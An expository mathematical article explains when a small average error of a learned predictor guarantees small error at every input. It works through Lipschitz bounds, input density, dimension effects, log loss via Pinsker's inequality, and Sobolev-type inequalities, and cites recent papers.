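# When small average error guarantees small error at every point: smoothness and input density

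## Average error and pointwise error

A learned predictor is a function that a computer fits to examples. It takes an input, such as the state of a machine or the text of a question, and returns a number, such as a valve setting or the probability that the answer is yes. Developers usually train a predictor to have a small average error over many examples, and they judge it by its average error on further examples from the same source. Many of the people who use it care instead about whether it is right on the one input in front of them.

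A predictor with a tiny average error may still be badly wrong on a small set of inputs, because a small set adds little to the average. But if the error changes only gradually from one input to the next, and every region of inputs turns up often enough, then a small average error guarantees a small error everywhere. The proof is short, but it is harder to tell whether these conditions hold for neural networks, the layered functions with many adjustable weights that most current AI uses.

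Control engineers have an especially clear need for accuracy at every input. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace a slow control algorithm with a fast neural imitation, which keeps the original's safety and stability guarantees only if its error stays below a fixed bound at every state. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, mention treatment recommendations for individual patients. The difference between average and pointwise error also matters for safety arguments about question-answering predictors, such as the one in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). One of its accuracy guarantees limits how often overconfident answers occur across queries but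 does not bound the error on any given query.

### Two measures of error

The inputs are drawn from a probability distribution P. The predictor f should match a target function f*, and the error function is their difference, e(x) = f(x) − f*(x). The shape of e matters more in what follows than the shape of f or f* alone.

*Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) uses a typical setting. Inputs are points in the cube [0,1]^d, or lists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and each training example pairs an input with the target's value there plus random noise. The noise makes learning harder, but e compares f with the true f*, not with the noisy values.

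The average error is

ε = √( E[ e(X)² ] ),

where X is a random input from P and E stands for the mean. Squaring keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling, and the square root brings the result back to the units of the output. Mathematicians call ε the L2 norm of e under P. Nobody can compute it exactly from finitely many examples, so developers use the root mean squared error over a set of test points, which approaches ε as the set grows.

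The pointwise error at a given input x is just |e(x)|. The sup norm, or uniform error, is the largest pointwise error anywhere in the domain:

‖e‖∞ = sup |e(x)|, over all x in the domain.

This second definition does not involve the distribution P, so an input that turns up once in a billion draws counts as much as a common one.

If the sup norm of the error is small, the average error is also small. If |e(x)| ≤ M at every x, then e(x)² ≤ M², so the mean of e(X)² is at most M² and ε is at most M. This holds for any f, f* and P, and Imaizumi notes that the same argument works for averages of other powers of the error.

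The value of ε alone does limit how common large errors can be. The squared error is at least t² wherever |e(x)| ≥ t, so the total probability of those inputs is at most ε²/t². With ε = 0.01, for instance, errors of 0.5 or more can affect at most 0.04% of inputs. This bound is enough for many purposes, but it doesn't limit how large the errors on those inputs can be or show where they occur.

### A spike that the average hardly registers

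Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Let e be zero except on a short interval of width w, where it rises linearly from 0 to 1 and then falls linearly back to 0. The mean of e² is w/3, so the average error is √(w/3), but the sup norm is 1 for every w.

| Width w | Average error ε | Largest error | Slope of the sides | Chance that 1,000 random test points all miss the spike |
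|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 1 | 200 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 0.018 | 1 | 2,000 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0058 | 1 | 20,000 | 90% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00058 | 1 | 2,000,000 | 99.9% |

Making the spike a hundred times narrower cuts the average error tenfold but leaves the largest error unchanged. So ε alone, however small, gives no bound on the sup norm of the error.

Ordinary testing does not show that the error is small at every point either, because the largest error on a test set is only a lower bound on the sup norm of the error. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) points out that one more random test point may show a larger error than all the earlier ones. In *HiPreNets*, Mulle, Kang and Gong (2025) warn that the true maximum may exceed the observed one, particularly in regions with little data.

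In *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) show such a spike in an ordinary fitted network and prove how many samples any algorithm needs to exclude such spikes. Their target is the one-variable function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), whose values run roughly from −1 to 2. They trained a network with 22 layers of width 50 on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples, passing over the data 5,000 times, and then checked it on about 17 million points. The mean absolute error (the L1 norm, which averages |e| without squaring) was 0.0028, while the largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much.

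The L1 norm, 0.0028, and the largest error, 0.19, together give an upper bound on ε, the root-mean-square error. Since e(x)² is never more than 0.19 × |e(x)|, the mean square is at most 0.19 × 0.0028, and ε is at most about 0.023. The largest error was therefore also much larger than the L2 average, by a factor of at least eight. This happened in one dimension, with a sample for every thousandth of the domain and no adversary searching for inputs with large errors.

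A spike in e can also come from the target. In another experiment, Berner and colleagues used a randomly generated network as the target and trained a second network to match it from 100 samples. The largest error (0.0027) was about seven times the average error (0.00039) because the target had narrow spikes between the sample points, which the training data did not capture. Ruling out spikes in e therefore requires both f and the target to be well behaved.

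Language models show a roughly similar pattern. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school arithmetic problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled each template in about 100,000 ways. They then recorded which versions three small models got wrong, taking a majority vote over repeated tries. Error rates were low, roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, but the errors clustered. On a problem about a juggler's coloured golf balls, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model run at low reasoning effort, occurred when one particular blank held the fraction 2/7. The other two models had errors clustered at particular values in other templates. The comparison with a spike is loose, because text has no width as an interval does. Still, a user whose problem contains one of these values faces a much higher failure rate than the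 average.

### From log loss to average error

Many predictors return probabilities, and developers train these on log loss rather than squared error, so ε has no meaning for them without a further step.

Consider a yes-or-no question x. Let r = f*(x) be the right probability of yes and q = f(x) the predictor's. The log loss is −ln q if the answer turns out to be yes and −ln(1 − q) if it turns out to be no, so its mean at x is

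−r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q).

This is smallest when q = r. Even then it is not zero unless the answer is certain, because nobody can predict a coin toss. The excess log loss is the amount above that minimum, and subtracting gives

r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the right probabilities and the predicted ones, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Averaged over inputs from P, the excess log loss is therefore a mean KL divergence.

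Pinsker's inequality turns this into squared error. For yes-or-no questions it reads

KL ≥ 2(r − q)².

We can prove this by holding r fixed and varying q. Both sides are zero at q = r. The derivative of the left side minus the right side is (q − r) × (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4), and the second factor is never negative because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. The difference therefore falls until q reaches r and rises afterwards, so it is never below zero. *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies* (Beretta, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) gives the version for any number of possible answers, with half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities in place of |r − q|.

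Taking the mean over P on both sides gives

ε² ≤ (mean excess log loss) / 2.

If the excess log loss is 0.001 nats (the unit of log loss under the natural logarithm), the mean squared error is at most 0.0005, and ε is at most about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points of probability.

The bound depends on excess log loss, but developers measure total log loss. To find the excess, they must subtract the loss that no predictor could avoid, which is unknown for most real questions. The bound also limits only the average error. Giving 25% to something whose right probability is 75% adds about 0.55 nats, so an average excess of 0.001 nats allows errors of that size on about 0.18% of inputs.

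Log loss is the more sensitive of the two measures for rare events. *Testing for Repeated Motifs and Hierarchical Structure in Stochastic Blockmodels* (2025) pairs Pinsker's inequality with an upper bound on the KL divergence, 2(r − q)²/min(q, 1 − q). This upper bound grows without limit as q nears 0 or 1, and the divergence there can be far above Pinsker's lower bound, 2(r − q)². For example, a predictor that gives q = 0.0001 where the right probability is r = 0.01 has an excess log loss of about 0.036 nats, more than 180 times Pinsker's bound. Converting log loss into ε discards this extra information.

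### What smoothness and density contribute

The spike in the table keeps its height while its average error vanishes, and it does so by growing steeper. A limit on steepness blocks this. The usual one is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of distinct inputs:

L = sup |e(x) − e(y)| / ‖x − y‖.

In one dimension, L is the steepest slope of the graph, which for the triangular spike is 2/w. If L is at most 20, a spike of height 1 in the interior of the interval must be at least 0.1 wide, and with uniformly distributed inputs the average error must be at least about 0.18. A measured ε of 0.01 would therefore rule out such a spike.

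A wide spike can still have little effect on the average error, because the average weights inputs by how often they occur. The density of P is the probability per unit of length (or of area or volume, in higher dimensions) near a given input. The uniform distribution on [0,1] has density 1 throughout. Suppose instead that P puts only one input in a million into the interval containing the spike. The spike can then be 0.1 wide and as gentle as before, with an error of 1 at its peak, and ε will still be no more than 0.001. A density lower bound, p_min, rules this out by requiring the density to stay above some positive number on the whole domain, so that a wide spike noticeably raises the average error. Imaizumi assumes this bound at the outset and describes it as important for estimating the target over the entire cube.

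Smoothness and input density are both easy to calculate when f and f* are linear. The error e is then linear too, so it cannot spike. Ding and colleagues show that the sup norm of e over the cube is at most √(d/λ) times the average error, where λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix, measures how far the inputs spread in the direction where they spread least. Take one dimension, with e(x) = cx for a constant c. When inputs are uniform on [0,1], λ is 1/3 and the largest error is √3, or about 1.7, times the average error. When inputs are uniform on [0,0.1], λ drops to 1/300. The error function is as smooth as before, but the largest error on [0,1] is now about 17 times the average error, because it occurs at x = 1, outside the range of the inputs.

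## How a Lipschitz bound turns average error into pointwise error

The triangular spike argument also works for any error function with a Lipschitz constant L, in any number of dimensions. If the error is large at some input x₀, it stays fairly large throughout a neighbourhood of x₀. We can bound |e(x₀)| from above in terms of ε by working out how wide that neighbourhood is and how likely an input is to fall in it.

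### The half-height argument

Write η for |e(x₀)|. Since e changes by at most L per unit of distance, so does |e|, and at any x within distance r of x₀

|e(x)| ≥ η − Lr.

Choose r = η/(2L). Then |e(x)| is at least η/2 throughout the ball of radius η/(2L) around x₀, and e(x)² is at least η²/4 there. Outside the ball e(x)² is at least zero. Taking the mean over P,

ε² ≥ (η²/4) × (probability that a random input lands within η/(2L) of x₀).

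The second factor is the ball mass. So far P can be any distribution at all.

An explicit formula needs a lower limit on the ball mass. In d dimensions a ball of radius r has volume v_d r^d, where v_d is the volume of the unit ball (2 for d = 1, π for d = 2, 4π/3 for d = 3). If the whole ball lies in the domain and the density there is at least p_min, the ball mass is at least p_min v_d (η/(2L))^d. Substituting this and solving for η gives

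η ≤ [ 4 (2L)^d ε² / (p_min v_d) ]^(1/(d+2)).

In the power d + 2, the 2 comes from squaring the error and the d comes from the volume of the neighbourhood, which shrinks as η shrinks. Halving the guaranteed η therefore requires cutting the mean squared error by a factor of 2^(d+2), which is 8 in one dimension and 4,096 in ten.

### Integrating the whole cone

The half-height argument is wasteful, because it counts the error as η/2 everywhere in the ball, even near x₀, and as zero outside it. The smallest values of |e| that are compatible with a height of η at x₀ form a cone. It has its peak at x₀, falls with slope L in every direction, and reaches zero at distance η/L. Integrating the squared height of this cone gives a better bound:

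ε² ≥ p_min ∫ (η − L‖x − x₀‖)² dx, over the ball of radius η/L.

The points at distance r from x₀ form a sphere with surface area d v_d r^(d−1), so the integral equals

d v_d ∫ (η − Lr)² r^(d−1) dr, for r from 0 to η/L.

Substituting r = (η/L)t turns this into d v_d (η^(d+2)/L^d) times the integral of (1 − t)² t^(d−1) from 0 to 1. Multiplying out the square gives 1/d − 2/(d+1) + 1/(d+2) for that last integral, which simplifies to 2/(d(d+1)(d+2)). The result is

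η^(d+2) ≤ (d+1)(d+2) L^d ε² / (2 p_min v_d).

With ε = 0.01, L = 1 and p_min = 1, the pointwise error at an interior point is at most about 0.053 in one dimension, 0.12 in two and 0.19 in three. The half-height formula gives a looser bound on η, but it is always less than twice as large.

*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) proves the inequality with the same cone. The inputs lie on a smooth m-dimensional surface inside a space with many more coordinates, and m replaces d. The constant is twice the one above because a curved surface can hold less volume near x₀ than a flat one, and the proof allows for a loss of up to half. The paper uses the inequality to turn a result about average error into one about the sup norm, for predictors trained with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant.

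If P has density exactly p_min on the ball and e is the cone itself, every inequality in the derivation becomes an equality, so no better constant is possible in the flat case. This error arises if f is half the cone and f* is minus half the cone, each with Lipschitz constant L/2. The triangular spike from the earlier table is the one-dimensional case, with height 1 and L = 2/w, and the formula gives ε² = w/3, as before.

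The exponent can't be improved either. With L and p_min fixed, the cone's average error ε shrinks in proportion to η^((d+2)/2) as η shrinks, so η is proportional to ε^(2/(d+2)). A small enough cone would therefore violate any bound with a higher power of ε.

The same exponent appears in other fields. Cannarsa, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Long Time Behavior of First Order Mean Field Games on Euclidean Space*, needed it for mean field games, which model very many interacting decision-makers. They average over a cube around x₀ instead of a ball, then choose the cube's size to get the best bound. In statistics, Kuchibhotla and Patra (2019), in *On Least Squares Estimation Under Heteroscedastic and Heavy-Tailed Errors*, list 2γ/(2γ + d) as the exponent for functions with smoothness γ. Setting γ = 1 gives 2/(d+2), and the exponent is larger for smoother functions.

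### Edges and corners

Near the boundary of the domain, part of the ball around x₀ lies outside the domain, where P has no mass. The error can therefore be higher at the boundary than in the interior for the same ε.

In the cube [0,1]^d the corners are the worst places. From a corner, each coordinate can move in only one of its two directions, so just 1/2^d of the ball lies inside. No other point of the cube keeps less than this, provided the radius η/L is at most 1/2. Every coordinate of x₀ has at least 1/2 of room on one side or the other, and the piece of the ball that extends in all the roomy directions fits entirely. That piece is 1/2^d of the whole. So for every point of the cube, corners included,

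η^(d+2) ≤ 2^d (d+1)(d+2) L^d ε² / (2 p_min v_d).

The extra factor of 2^d raises the limit on η by a factor of only 2^(d/(d+2)), which is always less than 2. Other domains can be worse than the cube, because the share of the ball that lies inside the domain can be arbitrarily small at the tip of a thin wedge or a cusp.

On an interval with uniform inputs, the corner formula gives η³ ≤ 3Lε². Kuchibhotla and Patra quote the bound η ≤ 2 L^(1/3) ε^(2/3) when f and f* each have Lipschitz constant L. The difference f − f* can then have a Lipschitz constant of up to 2L, for which the corner formula gives a factor of about 1.82 instead of 2.

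The paper also plots an example with the target f*(x) = x on [0,1] and every predictor f with Lipschitz constant at most 1. When ε = 0.05, the largest possible error is about 0.25. It occurs at the two ends of the interval and equals the corner formula's limit for L = 2. In the middle of the interval, the error can be only about 0.07, although the interior formula would allow 0.20. This is because f can't rise faster than the target, so e = f − f* can never rise. If e is positive in the middle, it must be at least as large everywhere to the left, which adds a lot to the average error. The general bound is looser in the middle because it uses only how steep e can be, not the fact that e never rises.

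Cannarsa and colleagues also use a boundary example to show that the exponent is optimal. Their function is a ramp that falls from 1/k at t = 0 to zero at t = 1/k and is zero elsewhere. They define it on the whole line, where it jumps at t = 0 and so isn't Lipschitz. On [0,1] the ramp has no jump and is half a cone at an end point, which confirms the exponent 2/3 for one dimension. Adding the mirror-image half fixes the example on the whole line.

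In high dimensions almost every point is close to some face of the cube. A random point in 100 dimensions has about a 2-in-10-billion chance of lying at least 0.1 from all of them. The effect on the bound is usually mild, because at a typical point the faces cut off only a little more than half of a ball of radius 0.1. Most of the ball's volume lies near its surface, and a displacement of 0.1 spread over 100 coordinates is only about 0.01 in each. The loss of volume approaches the full factor of 2^100 only near the corners.

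### The average error needed in each dimension

The table uses the cone formula to show how small the mean squared error must be to guarantee a pointwise error of at most 0.1. It assumes L = 1 and inputs distributed uniformly on the unit cube, so p_min = 1. Interior points are those at least 0.1 from every face.

| Dimension d | Mean squared error ε² needed at interior points | Average error ε needed at interior points | Mean squared error ε² needed at corners |
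|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.026 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0072 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0020 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³² |
| 100 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁴⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷³ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷⁶ |

In up to about three dimensions, a well-trained predictor can plausibly meet these requirements. In 25 dimensions, the average error would have to be smaller than the rounding error of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic for numbers near 1. Because the cone attains the bound, no proof from the same assumptions could relax these figures.

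Measuring such a small ε is also impractical. In ten dimensions, the cone of height 0.1 occupies about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the cube, so a tester would need roughly four billion random inputs to expect one inside it. A million test points with no error would therefore be almost no evidence against the cone.

The requirement depends heavily on L and η. In ten dimensions, raising L from 1 to 10 divides the permitted mean squared error by another 10¹⁰. Allowing a larger pointwise error η relaxes the requirement considerably. With L = 1, a root-mean-square error of about 0.003 is enough to keep the error below 0.5 at the centre of the ten-dimensional cube.

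### Does rescaling distance help?

One could object that the table treats high dimensions unfairly. Two random points in the cube lie about √(d/6) apart, which is 0.4 in one dimension and 4 in a hundred. With L = 1 in both cases, e can change ten times as much between typical inputs in the hundred-dimensional cube. Dividing distances by √d seems fairer. The distance between two inputs is then the root-mean-square difference between their coordinates, and a Lipschitz constant of 1 under this distance corresponds to L = 1/√d under the ordinary one.

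This loosens the requirement on mean squared error, which is proportional to 1/L^d, by a factor of d^(d/2): 10⁵ in ten dimensions and 10¹⁰⁰ in a hundred. For η = 0.1, the required mean squared error becomes 3.9 × 10⁻⁹ in ten dimensions, 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ in twenty and 4.6 × 10⁻⁴⁶ in a hundred. (At d = 100 the cone has radius 1 and extends outside the cube even when centred in it, but less than one part in ten thousand of its volume lies outside.) In twenty dimensions, this is a root-mean-square error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is extremely strict but no longer close to the limits of numerical precision.

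Stirling's formula shows what has changed. For large d,

v_d ≈ (2πe/d)^(d/2) / √(πd).

The rescaling cancels the factor of d^(−d/2) in v_d, which made the requirements in the table fall faster than exponentially. This leaves (η√(2πe))^d, or about (4.13η)^d, times factors that change more slowly. For η = 0.1, the required mean squared error still falls exponentially, by a factor of at least 2.4 with each added dimension, and in a hundred dimensions it remains too small to achieve in practice.

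The exponential fall disappears only if e hardly varies over the whole cube. For any x, |e(x₀)| ≤ |e(x)| + L‖x − x₀‖. Averaging this over random x gives

η ≤ ε + L × (mean distance from x₀ to a random input).

This bound doesn't need a lower bound on the input density. In *GeoQ*, Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026) prove a version that replaces the random inputs with a finite set of reference inputs where the error is known. If inputs are uniform on the unit cube, their mean distance from any point in the cube is at most √(d/3). If L is 0.1/√d, the pointwise error is therefore at most ε + 0.058 everywhere, whatever the dimension. But nearly all of this guarantee comes from assuming such a small L, which already limits the change in e between opposite corners of the cube to 0.1.

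### The target must be smooth too

The constant L in all these formulas belongs to the error function. A developer who limits the steepness of the predictor has controlled only one of the two functions in e = f − f*. Writing L_f and L_f* for the Lipschitz constants of the predictor and the target, we have

e(x) − e(y) = (f(x) − f(y)) − (f*(x) − f*(y)),

so L is at most L_f + L_f*. Nguyen and colleagues, who work on fast neural substitutes for slow physics simulations, prove that the size of the error changes at a rate of at most this sum.

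The same identity also implies that L is at least L_f* − L_f. If the target is steeper than the predictor, the error function must be steep too, and flattening the predictor raises this lower limit. If the predictor is constant, its Lipschitz constant is zero and e has the same spikes as the target. Berner and colleagues found narrow spikes of this kind between their sample points when they used a random network as the target.

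A target that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, and no continuous predictor can be accurate everywhere on it. Suppose f* is 0 to the left of some point in [0,1] and 1 to the right, as in a yes-or-no question with a sharp boundary between the answers. A continuous f takes nearly the same value just to the left of the jump as just to the right, so it must be wrong by about 0.5 or more on one side. The average error ε can still be small. If inputs are uniform and f climbs from 0 to 1 along a ramp of slope 100 centred on the jump, ε is about 0.029.

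Proofs that bound the error at every input without using the average error also need both functions to be smooth. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) bounds the largest gap between a learned model of a physical system and the system itself. It places a ball around each data point so that the balls together cover the domain. Inside each ball, the gap is at most the error at the data point, plus the radius times the sum of the two Lipschitz constants, plus an allowance for noise. The largest of these totals bounds the gap everywhere in the domain. The method requires a Lipschitz constant for the true system as an input.

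*Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares* (2025) similarly proves a uniform bound using a Lipschitz constant for the gap between predictor and target. The proof bounds the error on a finite set of points, then extends the bound to the inputs between them. Placing a point within δ of every input can take up to (3/δ)^d points in d dimensions. For δ = 0.1 and d = 10 that is about 6 × 10¹⁴, so this method scales badly with dimension, as the cone argument does.

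The sum L_f + L_f* can be much larger than the Lipschitz constant of e. If f is always exactly 0.01 above f*, then e is constant and its Lipschitz constant is zero, however steep the two functions are. A good predictor matches many of the target's steep stretches, so the slopes partly cancel in e, but knowing f alone isn't enough to confirm this. Nguyen and colleagues note that the constants are generally unknown in practice and that worst-case bounds can be overly conservative. They instead estimate the error at a new input as the average error at nearby reference inputs plus a correction learned from data. This estimate is often more useful than the worst-case bound, but it can be too low where e has an unexpected spike.

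### Why the average gradient is not enough

Finlay and colleagues recall that the Lipschitz constant of a function on a convex domain equals the largest norm of its gradient (the vector of slopes in each coordinate direction). The average norm is much easier to estimate from samples, but it can't replace the largest norm because a gradient that is small on average can still be large in a small region, much as an error can.

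In one dimension, the average absolute slope of the triangular spike is 2 for every width w, so limiting this average to 2 would still allow spikes of any width, with ε arbitrarily small.

In two or more dimensions, the average gradient norm falls as the spike narrows. A cone of height 1 and radius ρ has a gradient of norm 1/ρ on a ball of volume v_d ρ^d. With uniform inputs, the average gradient norm is v_d ρ^(d−1), which goes to zero as ρ does. In ten dimensions, a cone of radius 0.1 has an error of 1 at its peak and a maximum gradient norm of 10, but an average gradient norm of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹.

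Averaging a higher power of the gradient puts more weight on steep places. For the cone, the average p-th power is v_d ρ^(d−p), which still goes to zero with ρ when p is less than d. When p equals d, the average stays constant for the cone, but it can still go to zero for a spike with gentler, logarithmic sides. A bound on the average rules out arbitrarily narrow spikes only when p is greater than d. In ten dimensions, for example, a bound on the mean squared gradient does not rule them out.

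Researchers in semi-supervised learning ran into this problem in practice. They had labels for only a few of their many data points, and they filled in the rest with the function that matched the known labels and had the smallest average p-th power of its slopes. *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2017) credits Nadler, Srebro and Zhou with discovering that the usual choice, p = 2, becomes uninformative in two or more dimensions as the number of unlabelled points grows.

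El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues (2016) found in *Asymptotic behavior of ℓp-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* that, in the limit of many unlabelled points, the solutions are discontinuous when p is at most d and continuous when p is at least d + 1. *Analysis and algorithms for ℓp-based semi-supervised learning on graphs* (2019) illustrates the failure at p = 2 with two labelled points and 100,000 unlabelled ones in the unit square. The learned surface is almost flat, with a sharp spike at each label, and it becomes smoother for larger p.

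When slopes are estimated from data, p > d is not always enough to rule out spikes. These methods estimate slopes by comparing data points within a chosen distance of each other, so a spike narrower than that distance can have almost no effect on the estimates. The 2017 analysis proves that spikes return if this distance does not shrink fast enough as the number of points grows.

In trained image classifiers, too, the largest gradient can be far above the average. Finlay and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the gradient of the loss at each test image. For a network with no special training, the mean norm was 1.90 and the largest was 85.21. They also trained one network with a penalty on the average gradient, and another with an additional penalty on the largest gradient in each batch of training images. The means for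 these two networks were nearly equal, at 0.59 and 0.55, but the largest norms were 32.13 and 4.10. These largest norms are only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant of the loss, because the gradient may be larger at inputs outside the test set, and Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient over a sample can grossly underestimate the true constant.

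## Higher smoothness: Sobolev spaces, kernels and polynomials

Limits on higher derivatives give a stronger guarantee than a limit on the slope alone, and with enough derivatives, limiting their averages is sufficient. The second derivative measures how fast the slope changes, the third how fast the second changes, and so on. If enough of these are small, a spike in the error needs a wide base, which raises the average error.

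### Bounding k derivatives

Squeezing a bump to a fraction w of its width multiplies its k-th derivative by w^(−k). A bump of height η whose k-th derivative never exceeds M must therefore be at least about (η/M)^(1/k) wide. If η/M is 0.01, the minimum width is about 0.01 for k = 1, 0.1 for k = 2 and 0.32 for k = 4.

To turn this into a bound, take a ball of radius r around x₀ and compare e with its Taylor polynomial there, the polynomial of degree k − 1 that has the same value and the same first k − 1 derivatives at x₀. The two differ by at most a constant times M r^k. A polynomial of fixed degree can't be large at the centre of a ball and tiny on average over it, so |e(x₀)| is at most a constant times the polynomial's root mean square over the ball. That gives

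η ≤ C (ε r^(−d/2) + M r^k),

and choosing r to balance the two terms gives

η ≤ C M^(d/(2k+d)) ε^(2k/(2k+d)).

The constant C may change from line to line and depends on k, d, the domain and p_min, but not on e. *Multi-Spectral QPAT with Frequency Averaged Measurements* (2026), a paper on an imaging problem, states the inequality in this form, where M bounds both the function and its derivatives up to order k. At k = 1 the exponent is 2/(d+2), as in the Lipschitz result.

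The table shows how much the mean squared error must fall to halve the guaranteed pointwise error. The factor is 2^(2 + d/k).

| Bounded derivatives k | d = 3 | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4,096 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10⁹²⁵ |
| 2 | 11 | 128 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁴⁶³ |
| 5 | 6.1 | 16 | 4 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁸⁵ |
| 10 | 4.9 | 8 | 4,096 | 10⁹³ |
| 100 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 8 | 7 × 10⁹ |

The factor never drops below 4, because η can't shrink faster than ε. It depends on the ratio of d to k, so ten derivatives in a hundred dimensions give the same factor as one derivative in ten dimensions.

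The table leaves out M, which can grow very fast with k. The function sin(50x) has derivatives of every order, but its tenth derivative reaches about 10¹⁷. For a wave of frequency ω, M is about ω^k, and the factor M^(d/(2k+d)) approaches ω^(d/2) as k increases. For ω = 50, this limit is about 7 in one dimension and about 300 million in ten. Having infinitely many derivatives therefore doesn't help much if the function oscillates quickly in many directions.

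### Averaging the derivatives

A bound on the largest k-th derivative is hard to check for the same reason as a bound on the largest gradient. The Sobolev norm of order s, written S here, uses averages instead of largest values. It is the square root of the integral of the sum of e² and the squares of all derivatives of e up to order s.

The Sobolev embedding theorem gives the condition under which averages are enough. If s is greater than d/2, every function with a finite Sobolev norm is bounded and continuous, and its sup norm is at most a constant times S. (Strictly, this is true after correcting the function on a set of probability zero, which no average can detect.) The companion inequality brings in the average error:

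η ≤ C ε^(1 − d/(2s)) S^(d/(2s)).

Both this and the version for k bounded derivatives are cases of an inequality that Emilio Gagliardo and Louis Nirenberg proved independently. *A note on the Gagliardo-Nirenberg inequality in a bounded domain* (Li and Zhang, 2021) gives a short proof for bounded domains without cusps. Its version includes only the highest derivatives, so it needs an extra term, C times the L2 norm, to hold for a constant error, whose derivatives are all zero.

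The two exponents are equal when s = k + d/2, so a Sobolev norm, which averages derivatives over the domain, needs d/2 more of them to give the same exponent as k bounded derivatives. The embedding theorem for derivatives has the same gap. *Data-efficient Kernel Methods for Learning Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) quotes a form in which a function has k bounded, continuous derivatives if its Sobolev order exceeds k + d/2.

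In one dimension, a single averaged derivative is enough, and the proof takes two lines. If e(0) = 0, then e(x)² is the integral of 2e·e′ from 0 to x, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this by 2‖e‖‖e′‖, where ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. *Estimates on the stability constant for the truncated Fourier transform* (2024) removes the condition at 0 and obtains, on the unit interval,

η ≤ √2 ‖e‖^(1/2) ‖e′‖^(1/2) + √8 ‖e‖.

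For the triangular spike, ‖e‖ = √(w/3) and ‖e′‖ = 2/√w, so their product is the same for every width w. As w shrinks, the right side of the inequality tends to about 1.52, while the spike's true height is 1. For ε = 0.01 and a root-mean-square slope of 10, the inequality limits the error to 0.48. If the slope were at most 10 everywhere, the Lipschitz formula would limit it to 0.14.

### A proof through frequencies

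The role of d/2 is easiest to see by writing e as a combination of waves. Let ê(ξ) be the amplitude of the wave with frequency ξ, where ξ is a list of d numbers, one for each coordinate direction. The integral of |ê|² equals the integral of e², and differentiating s times multiplies the amplitudes by |ξ|^s, apart from factors of 2π. For this sketch, let e be defined on all of space with ∫e² = ε², and let S² be the integral of |ξ|^(2s)|ê|². (On a bounded domain, Li and Zhang first extend the function to the whole space, which raises its norms by at most a constant factor.)

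No wave exceeds its amplitude, so |e(x)| is at most the integral of |ê(ξ)| over all frequencies. Split this integral at a radius R. There is only a limited volume of low frequencies, v_d R^d, so by Cauchy–Schwarz they contribute at most

√(v_d R^d) × ε.

For the high frequencies, write |ê| as |ξ|^(−s) times |ξ|^s|ê| and use Cauchy–Schwarz again. They contribute at most S times the square root of

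∫ |ξ|^(−2s) dξ over |ξ| > R, which equals d v_d R^(d−2s) / (2s − d).

This integral is finite only if 2s > d. The volume of frequencies near radius r grows like r^(d−1), and the amplitudes have to fall fast enough to make up for it. Setting R = (S/ε)^(1/s) makes both contributions proportional to ε^(1 − d/(2s)) S^(d/(2s)), and adding them gives

η ≤ √v_d (1 + √(d/(2s − d))) ε^(1 − d/(2s)) S^(d/(2s)).

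The constant grows without limit as s falls towards d/2. *Lecture Notes for 18.155, Fall 2004* (Melrose, 2004) proves the embedding theorem itself in the same way, but with the weight (1 + |ξ|²)^s at all frequencies instead of a split.

### What goes wrong at s = d/2

In two dimensions the threshold is s = 1, and the standard counterexample is

u(x) = log log(1/|x|) for |x| < 1/e, and zero elsewhere,

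where e in the radius 1/e is the number 2.718. At distance r from the origin the slope is 1/(r log(1/r)). Wang (2015), in *18.156 Lecture Notes*, works out the integrals with the substitution t = log(1/r). The total rise towards the origin is the integral of 1/t from 1 to infinity, which is infinite. The integral of the squared slope over the plane is 2π times the integral of 1/t² from 1 to infinity, which is just 2π. So u has a finite Sobolev norm of order 1 but no largest value. Multiplying u by 0.001 makes its average and its Sobolev norm a thousand times smaller, and it is still unbounded.

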